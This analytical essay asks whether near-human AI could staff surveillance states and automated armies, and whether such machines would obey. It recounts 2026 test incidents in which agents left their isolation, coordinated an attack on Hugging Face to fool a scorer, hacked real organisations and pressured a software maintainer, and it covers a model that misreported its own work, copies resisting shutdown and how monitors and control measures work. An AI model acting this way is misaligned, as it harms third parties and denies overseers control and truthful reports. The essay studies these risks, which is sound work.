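Much of the work a ruler needs from a staff can be split among many copies of an AI system. In a city of 3 million people, the ruler could assign one copy to each resident to read their messages and track whom they met. Other copies could compare every officer's reports with everyone else's, plan each unit's supplies and draft the orders. The same software could control robot guards, but their number would depend on how many bodies factories could build. The Decoder's *anthropic says claude now writes over 90 of its code* describes an Anthropic scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. With that kind of help, 100 plotters would have the working capacity of a ministry, with only 100 people who might reveal the plot.

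If every developer reaches the same limit on ability, a developer with ten times as many chips as a rival can run ten times as many copies. It can then do ten times as much surveillance, but it gets only 1.6 times the output on work that follows the fifth-root rule. Near-human AI might therefore let a well-equipped government dominate its own population without giving it a comparable advantage over a rival state's generals.

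Large numbers are also a danger to the commander if the copies don't obey. One disobedient system of human ability is about as dangerous as one disobedient clerk, but three million could watch every official who might shut them down and simultaneously try many ways to prevent a shutdown. If the same training had given them all the same reason to disobey, they would not need to recruit one another slowly and in secret, as human mutineers do. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in a single attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. People could no longer count on outwitting the machines just because no single machine was cleverer than a person. They would still have some advantages, since they control the electricity and a deception that worked on one copy might work on all of them.

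The commenter in 2023 who thought near-human AI could not outwit the human species was therefore assuming a limit on how many systems run, or on how well they work together, as well as a limit on their ability. Aguirre's proposed cap on the computing power used to run AI would restrict numbers, but only if regulators kept lowering it as AI came to need less computing power. Governments could instead keep groups of machines on separate networks, or forbid them to exchange messages without human approval. An army would resist such rules, because its machines need to share what they detect to fight well.

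## Whether near-human AI would obey

If an army's machines can share what they detect, they can also pass each other instructions, so it matters a great deal whether each one obeys its commander. Limited ability does not guarantee obedience, because soldiers can refuse orders without outwitting their generals. In 1917 soldiers in dozens of French divisions refused to attack, although most of them went on holding their trenches.

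A machine can fail to obey in three ways. It may overreach, carrying out its task by means its commander has forbidden, as when a robot ordered to keep a convoy moving empties a hospital's fuel tanks. It may have independent aims, such as avoiding shutdown, and serve its commander only while that suits those aims. Or someone else may capture it, by stealing its codes, deceiving it about who is in charge or building in a secret loyalty beforehand. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) uses the term "genie behavior" for the kind of unsanctioned behaviour that AI systems showed in tests in 2026. The term presumably refers to the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended.

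Clearer orders and better training should reduce overreach, but they would not stop an intruder with valid codes. A machine with its own aims is the hardest problem to deal with, because it may behave perfectly until it can disobey safely.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another or the internet. The set included 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some exercises were impossible. Stuck agents found a way to leave messages for others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the following days. About 700 of them joined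 an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any exercise. But they expected an automatic scorer to disqualify any agent that had not found the answer in the intended way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the test included no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

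Most of this was overreach. In the reasoning they wrote before acting, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. Even so, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the message board at that stage quickly took part.

There was also some capture, although no human intruder was involved. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to a real company's systems. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. An automated army with the same weakness could obey anyone who appeared to have authority.

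The evidence of independent aims is harder to interpret. Some agents stopped working on their own exercises and collected access and information for the group, and some risked failing their exercises to help the group. Nobody had given them the aim of helping the group, but it grew out of their aim of passing the test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the report that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

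Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation* criticised these terms. OpenAI had chosen the dates, its agreement with the investigators limited them to seven questions, and it could remove non-public information from the report. OpenAI had also cut off access to the main model involved, so the investigators could not test it. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on that model had played a small part in the attack. One AI reader did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR discloses these limits and stands by its conclusions. The limits cast little doubt on the number of participants, but they make the findings about motives less certain.

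### Three breaches, 122 runs and a shelved model

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding with a contractor. Anthropic had also left off the safeguards it applies to released models.

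The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its targets were real in all four of its runs and continued. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. Software that it published as part of its attack ran on 15 real computers. The newest model, an internal one, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic saw no evidence of any model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That assessment seems fair for the models that believed they were in an exercise, but less so for Opus 4.7.

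Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to press the volunteer in charge of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

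AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. Some prompts also contained a mistake that led agents to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution. But in some runs an agent acted this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly.

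These cases all come from hacking tests, which ask a model to attack something. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is different, because OpenAI shelved a model it had meant to sell to the public in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more prone to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. Developers want a model to stay within its authority but also to keep working when it meets difficulties, and the new model was less "lazy" than earlier ones.

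Newer models are not always more obedient. Anthropic's newest model behaved best of its three models, though the company warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. OpenAI's newest behaved worse than its predecessor. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

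### Stopping a machine and commanding it

One reading of this record is that systems well short of superintelligence already exceed their orders. An investigator who worked on the Hugging Face case, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. The other reading is that near-human AI stays under control, because people discovered what the machines were doing and stopped it. AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alarm. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions from the public ChatGPT service. The company also says that the monitoring it was running in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

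The second reading is right that nobody lost control for good. But people were often slow to notice, and outsiders sometimes noticed first.

| Tester | Earliest known unsanctioned act | When the tester noticed | What outsiders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 May, when an agent left a message for others; the attack on Hugging Face was under way by 11 July | One team saw messages in late May; a security alert on 19 July led to the discovery of the attack | Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July |
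| Anthropic | April | 23–24 July | The two organisations it could reach had noticed nothing |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | A volunteer refused the malicious code |

The team that saw the messages in May did not convey their significance to the people who handled a related security problem in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warning signs. After Hugging Face shut them out, the agents spent nearly a week breaking further into OpenAI's own research systems. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success, and by a narrow margin.

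A hundredfold reduction in rule-breaking may also be too little for a large force. If safeguards cut the share of agents that would break the rules from 2 per cent to 0.02 per cent, 600 of the 3 million copies that one developer might run would still break them.

The second reading also leaves open whether the machines would obey a commander. If people can detect and stop disobedient machines, those machines are unlikely to take over the world, but they may still refuse orders. A government that puts down a mutiny has survived, but it had no reliable army while the mutiny lasted. People who expect near-human AI to give its commander force assume that it will obey him, and the events of 2026 are stronger evidence against that assumption than against human control in general.

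These machines did things their instructions had failed to rule out, so they didn't simply disobey. AISI never forbade its agents to contact real people, and Anthropic set no limits on where Claude could look. Better instructions would help, but military orders have gaps too. An officer who tells a platoon to hold a bridge relies on the soldiers to know the many things they mustn't do to hold it.

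### When the machine is armed

The tests combined hostile tasks, weakened safeguards, very difficult objectives and, in two of the three cases, an open connection to the outside world that the testers had either allowed or overlooked. This combination would be unusual in an office but is normal for an army, which can't use a filter that blocks every attack and often gives its forces objectives that turn out to be impossible. Armies also value persistence, so if developers have to trade it against staying within orders, as Jain suggests, a defence ministry at war will be tempted to choose the more persistent machine.

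Detection would have to be much faster in automated forces than in an AI laboratory. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is quick for a laboratory, but an armed drone could kill many people in half an hour. Pausing is also riskier in war, since a force that stops mid-battle may lose, and an enemy who learned what triggers a pause would try to cause one.

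Mistakes about what is real would also be more serious. Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it mistook the situation for an exercise. A commander could cause the same mistake on purpose. Some Turkish soldiers who took part in the failed coup of July 2016 said afterwards that their officers had told them it was a drill. A soldier in that position can see a crowd and ask somebody what is happening, but a machine may depend on its commander's network for most of its information.

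Commanders have always fielded forces that obey most of the time, so imperfect obedience wouldn't rule out an automated army. The risk depends heavily on whether the machines fail at the same time. If one machine in a hundred fails each day, the commander can send spares, but if every machine fails on the same one day in a hundred, the commander may lose the war that day, even though the average failure rate is the same. Copies of one model are more likely to fail together, and how quickly agents joined the attack on Hugging Face suggests that communication makes this worse.

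How much unreliability matters also depends on how long the commander needs the machines. Suppose a ruler's force has a 5 per cent chance each year of a failure serious enough to bring him down. His chance of avoiding such a failure for twenty years is only about 36 per cent. Someone planning a coup needs obedience for only a few nights and might accept the risk. Unreliable machines are therefore more of an obstacle to a lasting dictatorship than to a sudden seizure of power.

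A cautious government could wait for a better model, as OpenAI did when it gave up a planned launch. OpenAI did this in a competitive market, so competition doesn't always force developers to release whatever they have, though it still had the earlier Astra to sell. A government that is losing a war, or a president who expects to be in prison soon, has less reason to wait. Anthropic's warning that its models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons did not end its dispute with the US defence department.

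### Whom obedience serves

If engineers solved the problem, and machines stayed within their orders, had no aims of their own and listened only to their authorised commander, an AI takeover would be very unlikely. But machines that accept correction and leave decisions to people would also be very useful to a usurper. A president who wanted to close the legislature would have an army with nobody in it who might refuse.

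During the Hugging Face attack, a few agents refused to take part, one of them reasoning that the activity was "clearly unethical". OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Most people would sympathise, but nobody had authorised the destruction. An armed machine with the same disposition might defend a parliament against a coup, or it might wreck a lawful operation that it had misunderstood. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and keep to their original permissions. If that training works, it should make another such attack less likely, but it would not stop a coup led by the person entitled to give the instructions.

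The record gives little reason to think that plotters would be deterred by the unreliability of imperfect machines. The machines mostly failed by doing too much in pursuit of a goal, and they rarely refused. A plotter who orders his force to take the broadcasting centre by any means may be content with machines that overreach, at least during the coup.

A better reply distinguishes refusing orders from resisting them by force. Most of the French soldiers who refused to attack in 1917 did not march on Paris. Designers could likewise allow machines to stop and report, but never to use force on their own initiative. Stopping gives a machine very little power, so this adds little to the risk of takeover, and it denies a usurper the machines' help. OpenAI is already rewarding models for a related skill, stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible, but recognising an impossible exercise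 is far easier than recognising a coup. The protection is also incomplete, because a usurper may need only a small part of the force if the rest stands idle. An enemy could also try to convince the machines that their lawful orders were criminal.

Another reply is that machines can be completely obedient without obeying one person. They could follow a procedure that requires several officials to agree, or put the law above any commander, as proponents of law-following AI want. This removes much of the conflict, since the more reliably the machines follow the procedure, the harder it is for one person to misuse them. But the danger shifts to whoever can change the procedure, and capture becomes more important because a plotter who can't persuade the machines will try to forge the approvals.

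Some people would accept the risk of a usurper and put obedience first, arguing that a human tyrant will die and may be overthrown, whereas an AI takeover could be permanent. The case for obedience is very strong after an intelligence explosion, when a machine that trusts its own judgement over its commander's could be impossible to stop. If AI stays near human level, people have a better chance of stopping disobedient machines, as they did in 2026, while an obedient force could keep a dictator's family in power for generations. It then makes more sense to tolerate some refusals. Designers have to choose before they know how capable AI will become, and a disposition that suits guards of modest ability might be dangerous in more capable successors.

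A government could also make its machines as obedient as possible and rely on people to refuse orders in a coup. It would keep people in a few posts that any coup would need, such as those that release ammunition or approve deployments at home. A commander planning a coup would have a motive to replace them too, and could do so more easily if the force could already run without them.

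## How many people an automated force still needs

A commander can get rid of the people who might refuse an order only if the force can work without them. Lethal autonomy does little to make that possible because it takes only one decision away from people. A drone that picks its own targets still needs someone to fuel it, arm it and send it towards the enemy. Operational autonomy, a force's ability to run without human workers to supply it, repair it and plan its operations, is much harder to build.

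LessWrong users argued about this distinction in 2013. One thought that a tyrant with drones would still have to persuade the people who did this work. Another replied that he could threaten them with the drones. The first said that technicians would hardly launch drones against their own base. If the tyrant sent drones from another base, the people there would have to agree, and he would have started a civil war in his own forces, just as he would with rifles. The other side said a small group with a few drones could coerce a larger group into launching more, and so on. That works only if a few people can get the first drones into the air and keep them there.

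### The Predator's crew

The participants in 2013 relied on crew figures from the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011). The US Air Force said it needed about 168 people to keep one Predator, a remotely piloted drone, in the air for 24 hours. An F-16 fighter needed fewer than 100 people per mission. By these figures, taking the pilot out of the aircraft increased the number of people a commander had to rely on.

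Another participant noticed that the figures cover different lengths of time. The Predator's 168 people support a 24-hour flight, or 7 people per hour. If an F-16 mission lasts four hours, it needs up to 25 people per hour, so the drone appears to need far fewer. A general quoted by the blog Navy Matters (2018) used a third measure, the number of people operating one aircraft at a given moment, and by that measure the drone looks worse again.

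| Measure | Drone | Crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| People per patrol or mission | 168 | Fewer than 100 |
| People per hour of flight | 7 | Up to 25 |
| People operating one aircraft at a given moment | About 10 | About 1.5 |

Even the number of drones in these comparisons is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that a round-the-clock patrol could involve up to four drones. If 168 people supported all four, that would be 42 people per drone.

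A ruler who wants to watch a city day and night should count people per hour of flight, but a plotter who needs ten aircraft over the capital for one night cares more about how many people must turn up that night. Neither number measures how many people could stop the aircraft by refusing to take part. According to StrategyPage (2013), a flight of 20 hours or more needed over a dozen pilots and sensor operators because crews changed every four to six hours. Many of the other people supporting the flight repaired aircraft or studied video, and they might know little about what their work was for.

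One of those analysts, a civilian contractor in Florida, led the team watching a convoy in Afghanistan in February 2010. She reported children in the vehicles, then changed the word to "adolescents". An army captain ordered an airstrike, which killed at least 15 Afghans. The drone operation needed her work, but she had no direct contact with the captain and was in no position to refuse the strike. She was surprised to hear of it later, and told the investigator that it was not her job to second-guess commanders.

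The number of people a force needs still affects whether a plot can stay secret. In 2011 the Air Force was flying more than 50 drones around the clock. At 168 people each, 50 drones would take 8,400 people. If a plotter had to tell all of them, and each independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of warning somebody, the plot would have about one chance in 4,500 of staying secret. With a tenth as many people the chance would be 43 per cent, and with a hundredth it would be 92 per cent. A force can therefore become far more useful to a plotter long before it runs without people, although a plotter could also avoid telling most of the people involved.

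These crew figures are now out of date. The US Air Force is buying newer uncrewed fighters, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and wants one person to manage several of them.

### Choosing targets

Machines have gone furthest in taking over the choice of targets. The US defence department calls a weapon autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further human intervention after someone activates it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that Israel's Harpy drone, which hunts enemy radars, arguably met the definition of autonomous in the early 1990s. The V2U drone, which Russia deployed in February 2025, can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without a link to an operator.

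When a person still decides whether to attack, it is often because a rule requires it. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets and hunt in groups, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. A commander could remove that operator by changing the procedure, without waiting for better technology.

Drones account for about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. That figure doesn't measure how many of the decisions machines make. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopters. Operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their course after losing the signal, pick out targets by themselves and explode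 on impact. Ukraine's ground robots in 2025 mostly carried supplies and fetched the wounded, and people drove them remotely. A former Ukrainian defence minister has since launched an "Army of Robots" initiative, according to a headline listed in C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

An operator's choice of target can also become outdated. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm against a particular tank formation, which scatters before the swarm arrives. If the swarm then searches the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether a person has really selected them.

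### The American rules

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed this out about the 2012 rules, and Breaking Defense found that a 2023 revision added procedure but no major new limits. The revised directive, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not formally define the phrase.

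Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before the forces field them. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms or intended targets requires a new review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks. These rules do not cover cyber weapons or unarmed machines, including robots that only follow people around a city.

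These reviews may catch a weapon that malfunctions or that an enemy could hijack, but they offer little protection against a president who wants to misuse a working weapon, because all the reviewers are his subordinates.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. Just Security described the update as still pending in July. The White House wants the update to promote AI systems that "respect the chain of command", but the memorandum also requires AI use to be consistent with constitutional protections. These two requirements could conflict, as they do for the robot soldiers that Davidson and colleagues imagine, which must follow both the law and the head of state.

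### Piloting and planning

An Anduril executive said in a 2025 release quoted by Air Force Times that no operator "with a stick and throttle" flies the company's uncrewed fighter from behind the scenes. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril's YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators* describes an exercise in which the aircraft taxied and took off autonomously once airmen had started the process. Airmen also inspected it, loaded its weapons, gave it tasks in flight and handled its data afterwards.

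The first Collaborative Combat Aircraft unit would need "an order of magnitude" fewer people than a traditional squadron of remotely piloted drones, an Air Force spokesperson said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New CCA Unit at Beale Won't Be 'Schoolhouse'*. Much of this reduction comes from leaving the aircraft on the ground. Beale Air Force Base's *DAF begins ground testing for Collaborative Combat Aircraft* says the aircraft will seldom fly, because semi-autonomous aircraft don't need many daily flights to stay ready. In a long war they would fly often and need far more support. But a large stored force with a small staff would be ideal for someone planning a single night's action.

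Planning is mostly desk work, which near-human AI could do without robots. One participant in the 2013 argument guessed that it would be at least twenty years before machines could make an army's strategic decisions. Just Security says AI in the war in Iran was already automating, or advising on, steps before and after weapons are fired. Hill and Gerras (2024), of the US Army War College, quote former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall as saying, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," and they expect people to become a bottleneck in fast operations.

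Hill and Gerras also think that Russia and China have stronger reasons than the United States to let AI make military decisions. Both countries' working-age populations are shrinking, and their rulers fear that soldiers might challenge them. If that is right, the guardianship dilemma may lead some governments to accept a machine planner slightly worse than a general. But the prediction is based on incentives, and Hill and Gerras offer no evidence that either government has accepted one.

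### Repair, supply and manufacture

Work on the ground has proved harder to automate. People still have to refuel, arm, inspect and repair the uncrewed fighters, possibly at scattered airfields with few facilities. Air Data News' *US Air Force tests how small teams will operate* reports that in August 2026 the Air Force was still working out how many people that would take. Spare parts are a problem even for its existing aircraft. In February the head of Air Combat Command said spare parts would be his top spending priority if the budget grew, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aircraft Readiness Unit* coverage.

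The War Zone's *USAF Wants Collaborative Aircraft Fleet To Stress Parts Commonality For Forward Operations* reports that Major General Joseph Kunkel wants the two models of uncrewed fighter to share many components. A base could then operate with fewer specialists and spare parts, but more of its aircraft would depend on the same suppliers.

Near-human AI could weaken technicians' bargaining power before robots can do their work. Mechanics have this power because few other people know how to repair the aircraft. If an AI could diagnose a fault and talk a loyal but untrained guard through the repair, mechanics would lose much of it. The AI would help less with jobs that require practised manual skill, and a novice might damage an aircraft, but a ruler with plenty of aircraft could tolerate some mistakes.

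Making the machines takes many more people. In 2013 someone guessed that building a robot army would take about 270,000 workers, as many as Microsoft and Boeing had together. A critic replied that no tyrant could pay so many people for long enough or keep the project secret. But a tyrant might not have to do either if he took over an army that the country had already built for its own defence. The factory workers would already have built the machines, without receiving an order they wanted to refuse.

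Factory workers could still withhold replacements. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of the machines break down each week and nobody can repair or replace them. The ruler would have 92 per cent of his force after four weeks, 59 per cent after six months and 35 per cent after a year. A factory strike could eventually bring down a dictatorship, but it would work too slowly to stop a coup.

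### Policing a population

Surveillance already needs few people for each person watched. In September 2026 the US immigration agency ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would make it possible to monitor a million people, or $125 per person, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. The contract does not pay for officers to make arrests, which still require people at the scene.

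On paper, the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, also requires a human decision, because it bars arrests and searches based solely on AI output. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the department's chief AI officer can now waive its AI rules, including the prohibitions, if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". The courts could still enforce the underlying law, but no independent privacy office has to review a waiver first.

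Holding down a whole population is much harder than arresting a few organisers. In the comments on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, one commenter argued that occupiers and governments need people to accept their rule, because nobody can draw much power from a modern economy whose workers won't cooperate. The commenter argued that robots are no better than riflemen at persuading people to cooperate, and that no practical number of robots could protect a mine from a truly hostile population. A government that shoots protesters may face an insurgency, and the commenter guessed that governments lose insurgencies 5 to 20 per cent of the time.

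An opponent replied that consent matters less to a ruler who wants resources and doesn't need people's labour. The ruler's robots would guard the mines, and the mines would supply material for more robots. The first commenter allowed one exception, for a ruler willing to kill or expel everyone nearby. Another participant thought the two largely agreed about how occupation works, and that the deciding question was whether the ruler would be willing to kill or expel people.

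The ruler's need for human labour is just as important. Mass killing removes dockers, nurses and electrical engineers along with insurgents, and he can do without those workers only if machines can do their jobs. The first commenter's argument is therefore strong if the ruler has near-human software and clumsy robots, but weak if his machines can run the mines, farms and power stations.

A usurper at home has to govern the country he has seized, so he needs to hold its territory. Occupation may matter less in wars between states. Some commenters thought the argument dwelt too much on it, since recent wars have often aimed to wreck an enemy's missiles and factories instead of holding its territory.

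A common rule of thumb in counter-insurgency is to have about 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. A hostile city of 3 million would then need 60,000. If robots replaced all of them, 6,000 people could hold the city by looking after ten robots each, or 600 people by looking after a hundred each. The rule is for human guards, who can talk to residents and sometimes win their trust, so a ruler might need more than 60,000 robots.

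### The people who could still refuse

Some of the people an automated force still needs could stop it much faster than others. The times below are rough judgements that assume the ruler has ordinary stocks of fuel and parts.

| Who refuses | When the force would feel it | What could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of software keys | At once, or only at the next update | Near-human AI, if the rules allow it |
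| Network operators | Minutes to days | Near-human AI for most of the work |
| Technicians | Days to weeks | Near-human AI with capable robots |
| Parts suppliers | Weeks to months | Near-human AI with capable robots and factories |
| Makers of advanced chips | Months to years | New plants, quickly only after an intelligence explosion |

Civilian technicians can refuse more easily than soldiers, because they can resign without facing a court martial. American drone operations would have stopped without them in 2011, the Los Angeles Times reported. In the recent exercises with uncrewed fighters, the Air Force has been taking over work that contractors used to do. This makes sense for a force that may have to fight from remote airfields, but it leaves fewer people who are free to resign.

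A network operator can stop an attack from far away. Elon Musk said in 2023 that his company SpaceX had refused a request to extend its Starlink satellite service to Sevastopol, in Crimea, for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. Drones that operate without a radio link would not be affected by such a refusal, but they cannot receive new orders. A government can also replace a private operator with its own network, and near-human AI could do most of the monitoring and maintenance that doesn't involve hardware.

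Governments can drop reluctant suppliers before a crisis. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policy, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), and waivers last at most a year. A US appeals court has upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, C4ISRNET reported. Such measures protect a lawful government from a company that might fail it in a war, but they also leave it with suppliers who are less likely to object if a later president misuses what they sell.

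The most advanced chips are the hardest supply to replace. They come from a few factories, mainly in Taiwan, that use machines from a single Dutch company, so most of the people who could cut off the supply are beyond a usurper's reach. Near-human AI with capable robots could staff an existing chip plant, but building a new supply chain would still take years. An intelligence explosion might shorten this time by improving chip designs, machines and construction methods together. Even then, the usurper would have to build the first new plants with the tools he already had. The chips already in his drones would keep working in the meantime.

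An intelligence explosion could also speed up the replacement of technicians, because AI could design better robots and train them in simulation. Without one, capable robots might take decades to arrive, and technicians would keep some power to refuse orders even if AI did all the defence ministry's desk work.

Holders of software keys differ because a rule keeps them in their posts, and AI may already have much of the skill their job requires. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 and requires a person to review and approve any AI-written change to software functions critical for safety or security. A reviewer who suspected a secret loyalty could refuse to approve the change. But the Pentagon can revise the guidance, and a superintelligence might find a flaw that made the approval unnecessary.

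Fewer people may control software updates for military robots in future. On 30 September Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and provide robotic systems for all the American armed services. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that the command is not expected to be set up for another year. If it also managed the software in those systems, a small group of its officers could control updates to machines throughout the armed forces.

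A key that authorises only updates would not stop a usurper who had no need to change the machines. Designers could instead make the machines stop using force at home unless several institutions, such as a court and a committee of the legislature, renewed permission every week. A refusal would take effect within seven days, however few technicians the force needed. But the machines would also stop if an enemy killed the key holders or cut their communications. An army would therefore have good reason to want an exception for war, and a usurper could exploit that exception.
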